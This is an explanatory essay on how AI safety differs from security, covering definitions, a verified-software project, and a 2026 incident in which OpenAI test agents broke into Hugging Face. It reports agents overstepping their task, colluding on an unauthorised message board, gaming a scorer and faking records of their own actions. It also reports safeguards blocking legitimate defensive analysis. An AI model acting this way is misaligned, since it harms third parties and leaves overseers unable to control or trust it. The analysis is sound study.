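AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from harming people and the world around them, while security practitioners defend systems against attackers. They use many of the same methods, and a break-in often leads to the kind of harm safety researchers want to prevent. But an AI system can also do great harm when nobody is attacking it, in which case a security team may find nothing wrong.

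The table compares the two in their typical forms.

| | AI safety | Security practice |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | people and the world outside the system | the system, its data and its weights |
| From what or whom | accidents, wrong goals and, on broad definitions, misuse | attackers |
| What counts as failure | more harm than people will tolerate | a broken protection, even if no harm follows |
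| How people show success | low failure rates in expected use, and arguments about what the tests could miss | skilled attackers try to break in and fail; for some software, a proof |
| How people repair a fault | change the training, add filters or restrict the use, then test again | find the weakness, correct it and install the correction everywhere |

### Harm to the world and harm to the system

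Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm malicious outsiders do to the system. In aviation, for example, safety rules cover the condition of the aircraft and the procedures for flying it, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. Each needs its own experts and equipment.

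This difference explains a dispute about jailbreaks. When Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024, critics argued that tricking a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb hardly mattered, because the instructions were too naive to work. The critics had a point about harm to the world, but getting past the developer's guardrail is a security failure whether or not the instructions work. Qi and colleagues thought the guardrail was worth studying in its own right, since the harm it guards against would probably grow as models improved. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests support this view, because jailbreaking reduced the systems' accuracy only slightly.

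### Accident or attack?

Lin and colleagues classify problems by intent instead. If the harm comes from a software bug, a gap in the training data or a misaligned objective, they call it a safety problem, because no attacker set out to cause it. A security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to exploit or damage it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary succeed. When a chatbot accidentally gives a patient the wrong drug dose, there is a weakness and something valuable is at stake, but there is no adversary, so this is a safety problem.

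The two definitions usually agree, but they give different answers when somebody misuses a system that is working as its developers built it. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter and sends it to a thousand pensioners. Under the first definition, this is a safety problem because the letter harms people outside the system and leaves the chatbot undamaged. Lin and colleagues would treat it as a security problem because the fraudster acted on purpose. For malicious use in general, Qi and colleagues recommend combining safety and security work by training the model to refuse harmful requests, then protecting that refusal against people who try to get around it.

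### Where does the danger come from?

Google DeepMind's researchers group risks by their source, because the source largely determines the remedy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists four areas:

- Misuse: the user is the adversary, for example a hacker who has a model help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system is the adversary. It "knowingly" does harm that its developer did not intend.
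- Mistakes: the real world is complex. A system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: incentives or culture are at fault. The harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

Ordinary safety engineering works well against mistakes. Developers can release a system in stages, keep it out of extremely high-stakes situations, and have other software check its actions. Preventing misuse requires keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

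"Knowingly" is used unusually broadly here to cover any harm whose cause lies in the model or its training, so that the model could in principle predict it. The cause counts even if the model can't put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to detect it in the activations. By contrast, if a system makes a joke about death that is cruel because the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral.

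The next table applies the three sets of definitions to six cases.

| Case | What suffers first? | Accident or attack? | DeepMind's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | the system | attack | misuse, if the thief does harm with the copy |
| An attacker puts false records into a hospital model's training data, so that it misses tumours | the system, then patients | attack | unclear |
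| A chatbot recommends penicillin to a patient who has not mentioned an allergy | a patient | accident | mistake |
| A customer has a model help with a cyberattack on a power company | the power company | attack | misuse |
| A model gives its overseers convincing answers, although it has the information that they are wrong | people who rely on the answers | accident | misalignment |
| Thousands of trading agents follow their owners' instructions, all sell at once and crash a market | investors | accident | structural risk |

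The poisoned data doesn't fit neatly into one of DeepMind's areas. A human attacker caused the harm, but the hospital's model might also count as misaligned, because DeepMind's definition includes faulty training data among the possible causes of misalignment. The wrong medical answer could also fall under a different area. If the patient had mentioned the allergy and the model recommended penicillin anyway because its training had rewarded quick, confident answers, the case would be misalignment. Lin and colleagues would call the wrong answer a safety problem in both cases.

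DeepMind's researchers expect such overlaps and say their areas don't cover every risk. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its own weights, which combines misalignment with misuse. In such a case, the researchers would start with the remedies for both.

The fifth case matters most for the comparison with security. It is an accident by the test of intent, because no person attacked anything. But DeepMind's researchers treat the system itself as an adversary and borrow from computer security to limit what it can do.

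### No intruder and no broken rule

Suppose the online shop has an agent that handles complaints. The agent is allowed to answer messages, grant refunds of up to 50 euros and close cases. The manager asks it to reduce the number of open cases. The agent sends every customer a refund and closes all the cases, including dozens in which a new heater caught fire. Nobody at the company hears about the heaters, and the shop keeps selling them.

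The agent logged in with its own password and did only what its permissions allowed. No outsider read the customers' messages, the records are accurate and the service never went down, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. A security team would find no intruder and no broken rule, because nobody had written a rule about fires. To see what went wrong, somebody has to ask whether the agent's behaviour matched what the manager wanted, which is the central question of alignment.

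A security specialist could object that the profession has long dealt with insiders. Banks give employees valid passwords and still watch for fraud. DeepMind's second line of defence against misalignment likewise treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Such measures could have helped the shop, for example by requiring a person to approve closing any case that involves an injury or a fire.

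The objection shows that security methods are useful against misalignment, but someone must still decide which permitted actions are unwanted. After the fires, the company can tell the agent to report every dangerous product, and an agent that ignores this will be breaking a rule. But the next harmful shortcut may be one nobody has thought to forbid. AI safety is therefore not primarily a security practice, if "security" means defending a system against attackers. The claim is harder to defend if "security" means protection from any harmful behaviour by an AI system. Qi and colleagues note that some definitions from the security community make AI safety a part of AI security.

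### A flaw that engineers could patch

Security teams can often say exactly what is wrong with a piece of software. PHP, a programming language used by around 70 per cent of websites, had two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) gives the cause of each. In one, PHP could run out of memory while still setting up its data about a visitor's request, and its clean-up code would then treat the unfinished data as valid. In the other, PHP kept some data about a request after releasing the memory behind it, so a later request could use the stale data.

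Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* traces the bug to an old design decision. When memory ran out, PHP stopped mid-task and jumped straight to its clean-up code, leaving data half-finished. An attacker could send carefully chosen content that exploited this data to run their own code. Once engineers understood this sequence, they could change it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released four corrected versions, one for each supported branch of the language.

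According to Tom's Hardware, the maintainers had known about the problem for two years and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. About 73 per cent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* adds that version numbers did not reliably show whether a server was safe, and that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. About three weeks after the release, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, partly because the attack is hard to carry out on a real website.

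Still, everyone agreed that the repair was to install the corrected code. A server either has that code or doesn't, even if its owner struggles to find out which.

The agent that closed the heater cases has no such faulty line. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, the manager's request and the messages it received. A developer can train it further, but that may only hide the bad behaviour, as some remedies for emergent misalignment did. Developers can sometimes find a cause in the training data, as Anthropic did when Claude answered English questions in Russian. Even then, they have to test the retrained model to learn what else changed.

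This contrast is partly between ordinary software and trained models, and only partly between security and safety. Jailbreaks are a security problem, but developers can't patch them the way engineers patched PHP. Even after OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6, testers expected to find more jailbreaks. Conversely, an emergency stop that fails because of one bad line of code is a safety problem that is easy to fix.

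### What engineers can prove

For some software, engineers can go further and prove that a certain kind of failure cannot happen. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in checking software, announced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Many libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if it crashes. These tests can't try every input, so Claude turned them into exact mathematical statements and wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

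The work also revealed faults that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude could correct the faults it found and write new proofs for the corrected software.

Compare a simplified version of such a statement with the one that an alignment researcher would like to prove:

- For every input x of at most n bytes, the program does not crash on x.
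- For every request x, the model does what its developer intends.

A computer can check a proof of the first statement because "crash" has an exact meaning. Nobody has given "what its developer intends" an exact meaning that covers everything people ask a language model to do, so there is no precise statement to prove.

The online shop has both kinds of requirement. Its discount rule is easy to state: for every order of p euros and every discount of d per cent, charge p × (1 − d/100) euros. An agent could have passed the original test with code written for a single 50-euro order, but nobody could have proved that this code obeyed the rule. The requirement to "deal with complaints properly" has no comparable formula.

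Even where a formula exists, it covers only what its writers thought to include. РБК-Украина notes that the libraries' guarantees hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and only for certain programs in a simulated Linux environment. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that verified software can still behave unexpectedly, because its designers can't foresee everything people will do with it.

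Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that suggests how much it helps to know the intended rule. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of software with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. They tried several methods, with and without telling the model the rule.

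| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Some of the gain probably came from the hint, since a rule that the code breaks also suggests where to look. The model may also have seen some of the older bugs in training, though that could have helped it in both conditions. The gap is still large. Somebody could write down the rules for these programs, but an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot is aligned has no complete rule to start from.

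### What AI security covers

Security specialists have widened their field as AI has changed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, say that early work dealt mostly with inputs that fool image classifiers and with poisoned training data. They now define AI security as the challenges, capabilities and practices where cybersecurity and AI meet. This includes protecting model weights, judging whether a model makes cyberattacks more likely, using AI to defend computers and containing AI agents that may be malicious.

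The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Security*, divides the subject more simply into security *of* AI, security *with* AI and security *from* AI. He names the three topics without defining them, but projects in the agenda by Gekker and colleagues fit them well:

| Schneier's topic | A project from the agenda |
|---|---|
| Security of AI | build tamper-resistant hardware that guards a model's weights |
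| Security with AI | develop AI that writes software with fewer weaknesses |
| Security from AI | work out how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on |

Security of AI, which treats the model as another valuable asset to protect, is closest to traditional practice. Security with AI uses the model as a tool, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Security from AI overlaps most with AI safety because the model can be the source of the harm.

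Gekker and colleagues based the agenda on the views of more than 20 experts, including 14 who scored the proposals at a workshop. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents, and then rules for what agents may do. They also rated the proposals for cost-effectiveness, weighing importance against the effort required and the work already under way. A shared online collection of guidance came first, and a standard vocabulary for the field came ninth.

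The precise order deserves little weight because there were so few raters. Four authors also work for companies whose business matches what the agenda recommends. Three work for a security-testing company, and one works for a start-up that develops tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers knew of it when they checked the paper.

The agenda's choice of topics is more informative than its ranking of them. None of its 18 priority areas is specifically about accidents such as wrong medical advice or diagnoses that are less accurate for some groups of patients. One area comes close to alignment. It covers proposed mechanisms that provably prevent particular dangerous actions, such as sending a model's weights out of the company without permission. Engineers can state such a rule because it concerns a specific action and not everything the developer might want.

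### Why an aligned system can be easier to misuse

Success in one field can create more work for the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a hypothetical future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that a misaligned AGI may try to take power from people, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. But an aligned AGI does what the people in charge of it want, and they may want to seize power themselves. They could not rely on a misaligned system to carry out such a plan.

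A more reliable model is more useful to a criminal. A fraud might take ten steps, and a model might be capable of all of them but follow each instruction only 60 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole fraud succeeds with a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. If better alignment with the user raises the rate to 99 per cent per step, the probability rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. The same improvement would turn a useless assistant into a good one for an honest customer.

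Alignment can also reduce misuse, depending on whose intentions the system follows. A model that refuses to help with fraud because its developer wants it to will be less useful to a criminal customer. But this does not protect against misuse if the developer has bad intentions, or if someone steals the weights and retrains the model.

Both halves of the argument are open to dispute. One objection is that a misaligned AGI would gain little from extreme power, since a moderate amount is enough for most purposes and seizing more has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AGI with a limitless goal, such as maximising pleasure, would always benefit from more resources, and that a sufficiently superior system might acquire them easily. Another objection is that an AGI might follow a collection of habits instead of one consistent goal. They answer that a system able to plan could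 still recognise that power is useful, and that training might favour power-seeking habits even in a system that could not plan. They concede that this is somewhat speculative and that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the trade-off between aligning a system and preventing its misuse varies with the circumstances and is not inescapable. In principle, developers could find ways to align a system without making it easier to misuse, but many current techniques plausibly do make misuse easier. They therefore recommend combining alignment with robustness, methods for controlling a system even if it is misaligned, and especially good governance. They think today's systems may involve the same trade-off, with less at stake.

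Security measures can also get in the way of safety. Qi and colleagues point out that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, which are the ones that affect most patients and customers. Safety measures can also weaken security. Lin and colleagues give the example of openness about how a model works, which helps people find its faults but may also show attackers where it is weak. Safety mechanisms may also need protection, since an emergency stop is of little use if an attacker can disable it.

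A measure can also work for safety but fail for security. Developers can put a hidden mark, or *watermark*, in a model's text so that software can recognise it later. This helps identify AI-written text when people pass it on without trying to disguise it, as many do, but someone who wants to hide its origin can reword it until the mark disappears. Qi and colleagues warn that lawmakers may adopt watermarks to identify undisguised text and expect them to work against deliberate disguise too.

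The history of medical devices shows that attention to safety does not automatically bring attention to security. American manufacturers already had to manage their products' risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cyberattacks. A 2022 law made this a requirement.

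## Is an AI system that acts like an attacker a safety problem or a security problem?

An AI system that acts like an attacker can be both a safety problem and a security problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was a security problem for Hugging Face. It was also a safety problem because the agents were misaligned, meaning that they did something OpenAI had neither asked for nor wanted. People still disagree about which failure mattered more, and they favor different remedies depending on their answer.

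### A gap in the definitions

Lin and colleagues sort problems by intent, putting misaligned objectives under safety and deliberate attacks under security. The adversaries they list are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders.

A system that knowingly works against its developer fits both descriptions. Its objective is misaligned, so it belongs under safety. But it also looks for a weakness in something valuable and exploits it, so the only thing missing from an ordinary attack is a human attacker. (DeepMind's four risk areas avoid this gap by allowing the AI system itself to be the adversary.)

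One way to close the gap is to count only human intentions. The break-in at Hugging Face would then be a safety problem. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before anyone told it where the agents came from. If a criminal had been running them, the break-in would have been a security problem. Its classification would therefore depend on who turned out to own the agents, even if the stolen data and the repairs were the same.

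The other way is to count an AI system's intentions too, but then we have to decide when it has any. A defender can avoid this question by treating a system as an adversary if it searches for ways around a protection and tries another way when one fails. Hugging Face needed the same defences whether or not the agents meant to attack it.

Classifying problems by what is harmed, as Qi and colleagues do, doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's models damaged Hugging Face's system, which was harm to the outside world from OpenAI's perspective but harm to the system itself from Hugging Face's.

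### The security mindset

Some safety researchers had long argued that AI developers should think like security engineers even when there is no human attacker. The best-known version of this argument is MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an imaginary conversation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

One of his examples is a more extreme version of the system that fails on one input in a million. Bad inputs are so rare that giving the system a billion random inputs a second would not make it misbehave before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker might still find a bad one.

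Yudkowsky mainly argues that the danger comes more from *optimisation*, a strong search for some outcome, than from hostility. Such a search can push a system into rare states that its designers never imagined, even if nobody wishes them harm.

He distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. To protect a file of passwords, an ordinarily paranoid programmer might encrypt the file and hide the key. But the computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker might find a way to make it do so. A programmer with the security mindset would try to design the system without assuming that nobody can read the file. The computer can store only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the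 stored hash. An attacker who reads the file then doesn't get the passwords directly, though a weak one such as "password" is still easy to guess.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve very fast overnight, while nobody was watching, he replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could instead stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it. It could also be limited to methods its operators have approved, so they don't have to think of every method to forbid.

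His sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that developers can't add this kind of robustness to a new system at the end, because every part that faces strong optimisation has to be robust, along with every part that interacts with it. One of his characters estimates that a secure version of a novel project takes at least two more years or 50 per cent more time, whichever is less. This is a fictional character's guess, but it shows why a company in a race might put the work off.

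Safety and security still have different aims. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains that computer security has to withstand intelligent adversaries, while AI safety also tries to design a system that doesn't become one.

### Is training a model like defending a computer?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with computer security misleads people. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning has too many strange results of its own for people to borrow intuitions from another field. He adds that a "security mindset" would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

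Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will find what gets through and use that, so before long the product will block almost none. An alignment technique that produces a model with good values 99 per cent of the time should work about as well the next time, because the training program doesn't look for ways to defeat it. He considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

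He accepts that users attack models after release, but he thinks the pressure comes from the users, since ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. He also doesn't think good values require perfect resistance to attack. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly, but decent people try to avoid those situations, and he expects an AI system could learn to do the same.

One answer in Yudkowsky's essay is that if optimisation is the danger, training can cause trouble without an adversary, as it does in reward hacking. Pope says that training on a score almost never produces a system that aims at the score itself. Later experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI are evidence against this, because as training went on, o3's behaviour depended more and more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

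Another answer is that the trained system may itself become the adversary. Pope agrees that a sufficiently catastrophic alignment failure would have this result. But he replies that the possibility does not make today's training adversarial, and that researchers should aim for methods that don't create hostile systems. Yudkowsky wants that too but thinks it is much harder than Pope does. They therefore disagree largely about how likely training is to produce a system that works against its developers.

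The meaning of "99 per cent" also matters. If 99 out of 100 trained models have good values, nobody is deliberately picking the hundredth. But if one model behaves well in 99 per cent of its runs and a company starts 10,000 copies, about 100 of them will behave badly. If those copies can share what they find with the rest, the rest may start behaving badly too.

### What happened at Hugging Face

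The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task gives a model a program with a known weakness, and the model must exploit that weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. So OpenAI had asked its models to attack software, but only the programs in the test.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left out the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous cyber work, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try.

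A fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that other protections were missing too. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products and without the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. It also didn't monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests, though it did so for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because a monitor can read a model's reasoning without making the model less capable.

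OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords or keys, but that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI found that they had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

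Several people had a chance to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, but its leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating |
| About 8 July | OpenAI had repaired the affected service and restarted the tests |
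| 10–13 July | Agents found a way into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert led staff to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, notified the company and announced its involvement |

According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI knew about it and had already gone to the police. Its investigators then ran into a conflict between safety and security when they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

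### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already figured out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

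Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but then pointed to the goal of finding a solution. Another paused because the task did not permit harm to real systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it described as authorisation. Some agents refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The word "knowingly" fits at least in the sense that the agents' reasoning often included the objection before they acted.

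The independent investigation had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators write that they pointed out every removal that was important to their conclusions.

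### The case that alignment failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the cause was models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The company identifies four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

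The test results support this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 22 per cent of the tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some were impossible because the weakness named in the task could not be exploited. An agent that reported this would have had little reason to go any further.

OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. During that run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them in ways their tasks did not require, and training reinforced the behaviour. Severe cases of unauthorised communication also became more common. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that optimisation can find flaws without anyone plotting. It does not show that the models were hostile to people, as the agents were pursuing a test score. The refusals fit Pope's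 view that models can learn to steer away from bad behaviour, although the agent that accepted "GO" soon dropped its objection.

Better alignment could probably have prevented much of the attack. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into the systems around it. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold. Even that may not be enough. If 5 per cent of 10,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five, and one of them could tell other agents how to attack.

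An alignment failure does not explain why a model in a test could reach another company, or why OpenAI took so long to find out. Testers also sometimes have to weaken a model's refusals to measure what it can do, and then they can't rely on its good behaviour to keep the test safe.

### The case that OpenAI neglected basic precautions

Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian report on TechCrunch interviews, quotes several security specialists who saw a familiar kind of mistake and blamed the people who set up the test. Martin Boone said it looked like human error and that an isolated test environment should have no connection to the internet. Jake Williams called it a huge failure of control. Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that the containment had failed while other protections were switched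 off.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating anything that runs code and monitoring how machines use their passwords. It describes the attacker's speed and independence as new, but its techniques as familiar.

OpenAI's own findings strongly support this view. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already seen warning signs in May, yet the tests continued. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

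Stronger precautions would have contained the agents, but they don't explain why agents with a narrow task attacked a real company, or why some joined in while others refused. In a test, it is reasonable to rely on containment, which works whatever the agents' motives. But a customer may give an agent internet access and passwords because its work requires them. OpenAI can't isolate that agent without making it useless, so how it behaves still matters.

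Precautions may also become harder to rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had studied how to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. Overseers may read the same records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked contained successful fakery, all of it small-scale. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

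### Who made the decisions?

Other critics object to either explanation if it draws attention away from OpenAI's managers. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may help the company defend itself. They want more attention to the environment OpenAI designed and its managers' decisions. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

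The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who compared the incident to a chemical spill. If a company's chemical ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, he said, people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemical.

The objection is fair about choices that people made. Managers could have required monitoring on every dangerous test, or given one person the authority to stop the tests after the warnings in May. Either decision might have prevented the break-in. But blaming managers doesn't explain to engineers why the agents behaved as they did, and investigators need to know that to judge whether the managers should have foreseen it. The managers had some warning, since OpenAI's own documentation described GPT-5.6 Sol as more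 likely than its predecessor to bypass restrictions and take unauthorised actions, according to RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026).

### Can both explanations be right?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to combine the two explanations in an essay for their publication, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented this incident. But they reject the idea that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security practices, because keeping increasingly capable agents under control is still an unsolved problem. They agree with safety researchers that technical and political action is urgent.

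Their compromise leans towards security. They expect extra investment in restrictions outside the model to do more good than extra investment in alignment. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, which partly answers the complaint about managers. They also recommend strengthening the defences of possible targets, because neither alignment nor outside restrictions will stop criminals who run their own agents.

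Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. But they find the incident somewhat reassuring, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is true of this case, but the faked transcripts suggest that developers should not expect agents to remain this bad at hiding their misbehaviour for long.

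The case for better precautions is stronger for the July break-in itself, because OpenAI already had monitoring that could have helped, while nobody yet knows how to train a model that never looks for a way around its limits. Alignment becomes more important for agents that do real work with real access, because the developer can't remove every opportunity to do harm. OpenAI's new measures address both precautions and alignment. It has tightened isolation and monitoring, and it is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

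### Keeping a model inside the company

A company might respond by not releasing its most dangerous models. In November 2026, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

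Withholding a model keeps criminals from using it through a public product, and strong security can make its weights harder to steal. But an internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one, and it may also have access to the company's own computers. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

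## How wide should the field of AI safety be?

AI safety should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, as long as each project names the harm it aims to reduce. The two usual limits on the field, to catastrophic risk or to engineering methods, leave out too much of the work that safety researchers already do. But a wide and vague field makes it easier for companies to pass off ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

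The choice has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who works together and which experts governments consult. The UK's institute, for example, removed bias from its remit when it took "safety" out of its name.

### Any research that reduces harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, the field includes work on privacy, misinformation, and whether a hiring program unfairly rejects women, just as much as work on whether an agent could escape its developer's control.

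Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think they often apply a different one. They distinguish a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are using, from an *operative* concept, which determines how they actually use a word. An employer who says anyone with the right skills is welcome, but only interviews graduates of two universities, has a wide manifest concept of a good candidate and a narrow operative one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety shows a similar tension. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

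One narrower definition limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods often apply to harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both, so researchers who study only bomb instructions may miss the common cause. The definition also excludes researchers for a poor reason. If two teams ran the same experiment on today's chatbots, only the team that linked its results to future catastrophes would count as doing safety research.

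Under another definition, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in technical systems and estimates and manages the risks. This definition fits work on robustness, but it leaves out philosophical arguments about whether an intelligent agent would seek power and proposals to license the most powerful models, because neither uses engineering methods.

Even the wide definition excludes some research on AI and values. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work that does not mainly aim to reduce harm, such as research on who may legitimately exercise power through AI or how AI could enable new forms of political representation.

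They argue convincingly that the wide definition best explains what safety research has in common. Their argument that it would also lead to less harm is less convincing. It compares three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent, while the others first set aside projects that deal with the wrong harms or use the wrong methods. The first community is bound to do at least as well, since it can choose any project the others can. But real funders can't rank projects so reliably, and specialists may judge work in their own area better than a mixed panel would.

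They do have a good answer to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention. Under the wide definition, research on catastrophes would still come first, but only if it promised to prevent the most harm.

### The case for a narrower field

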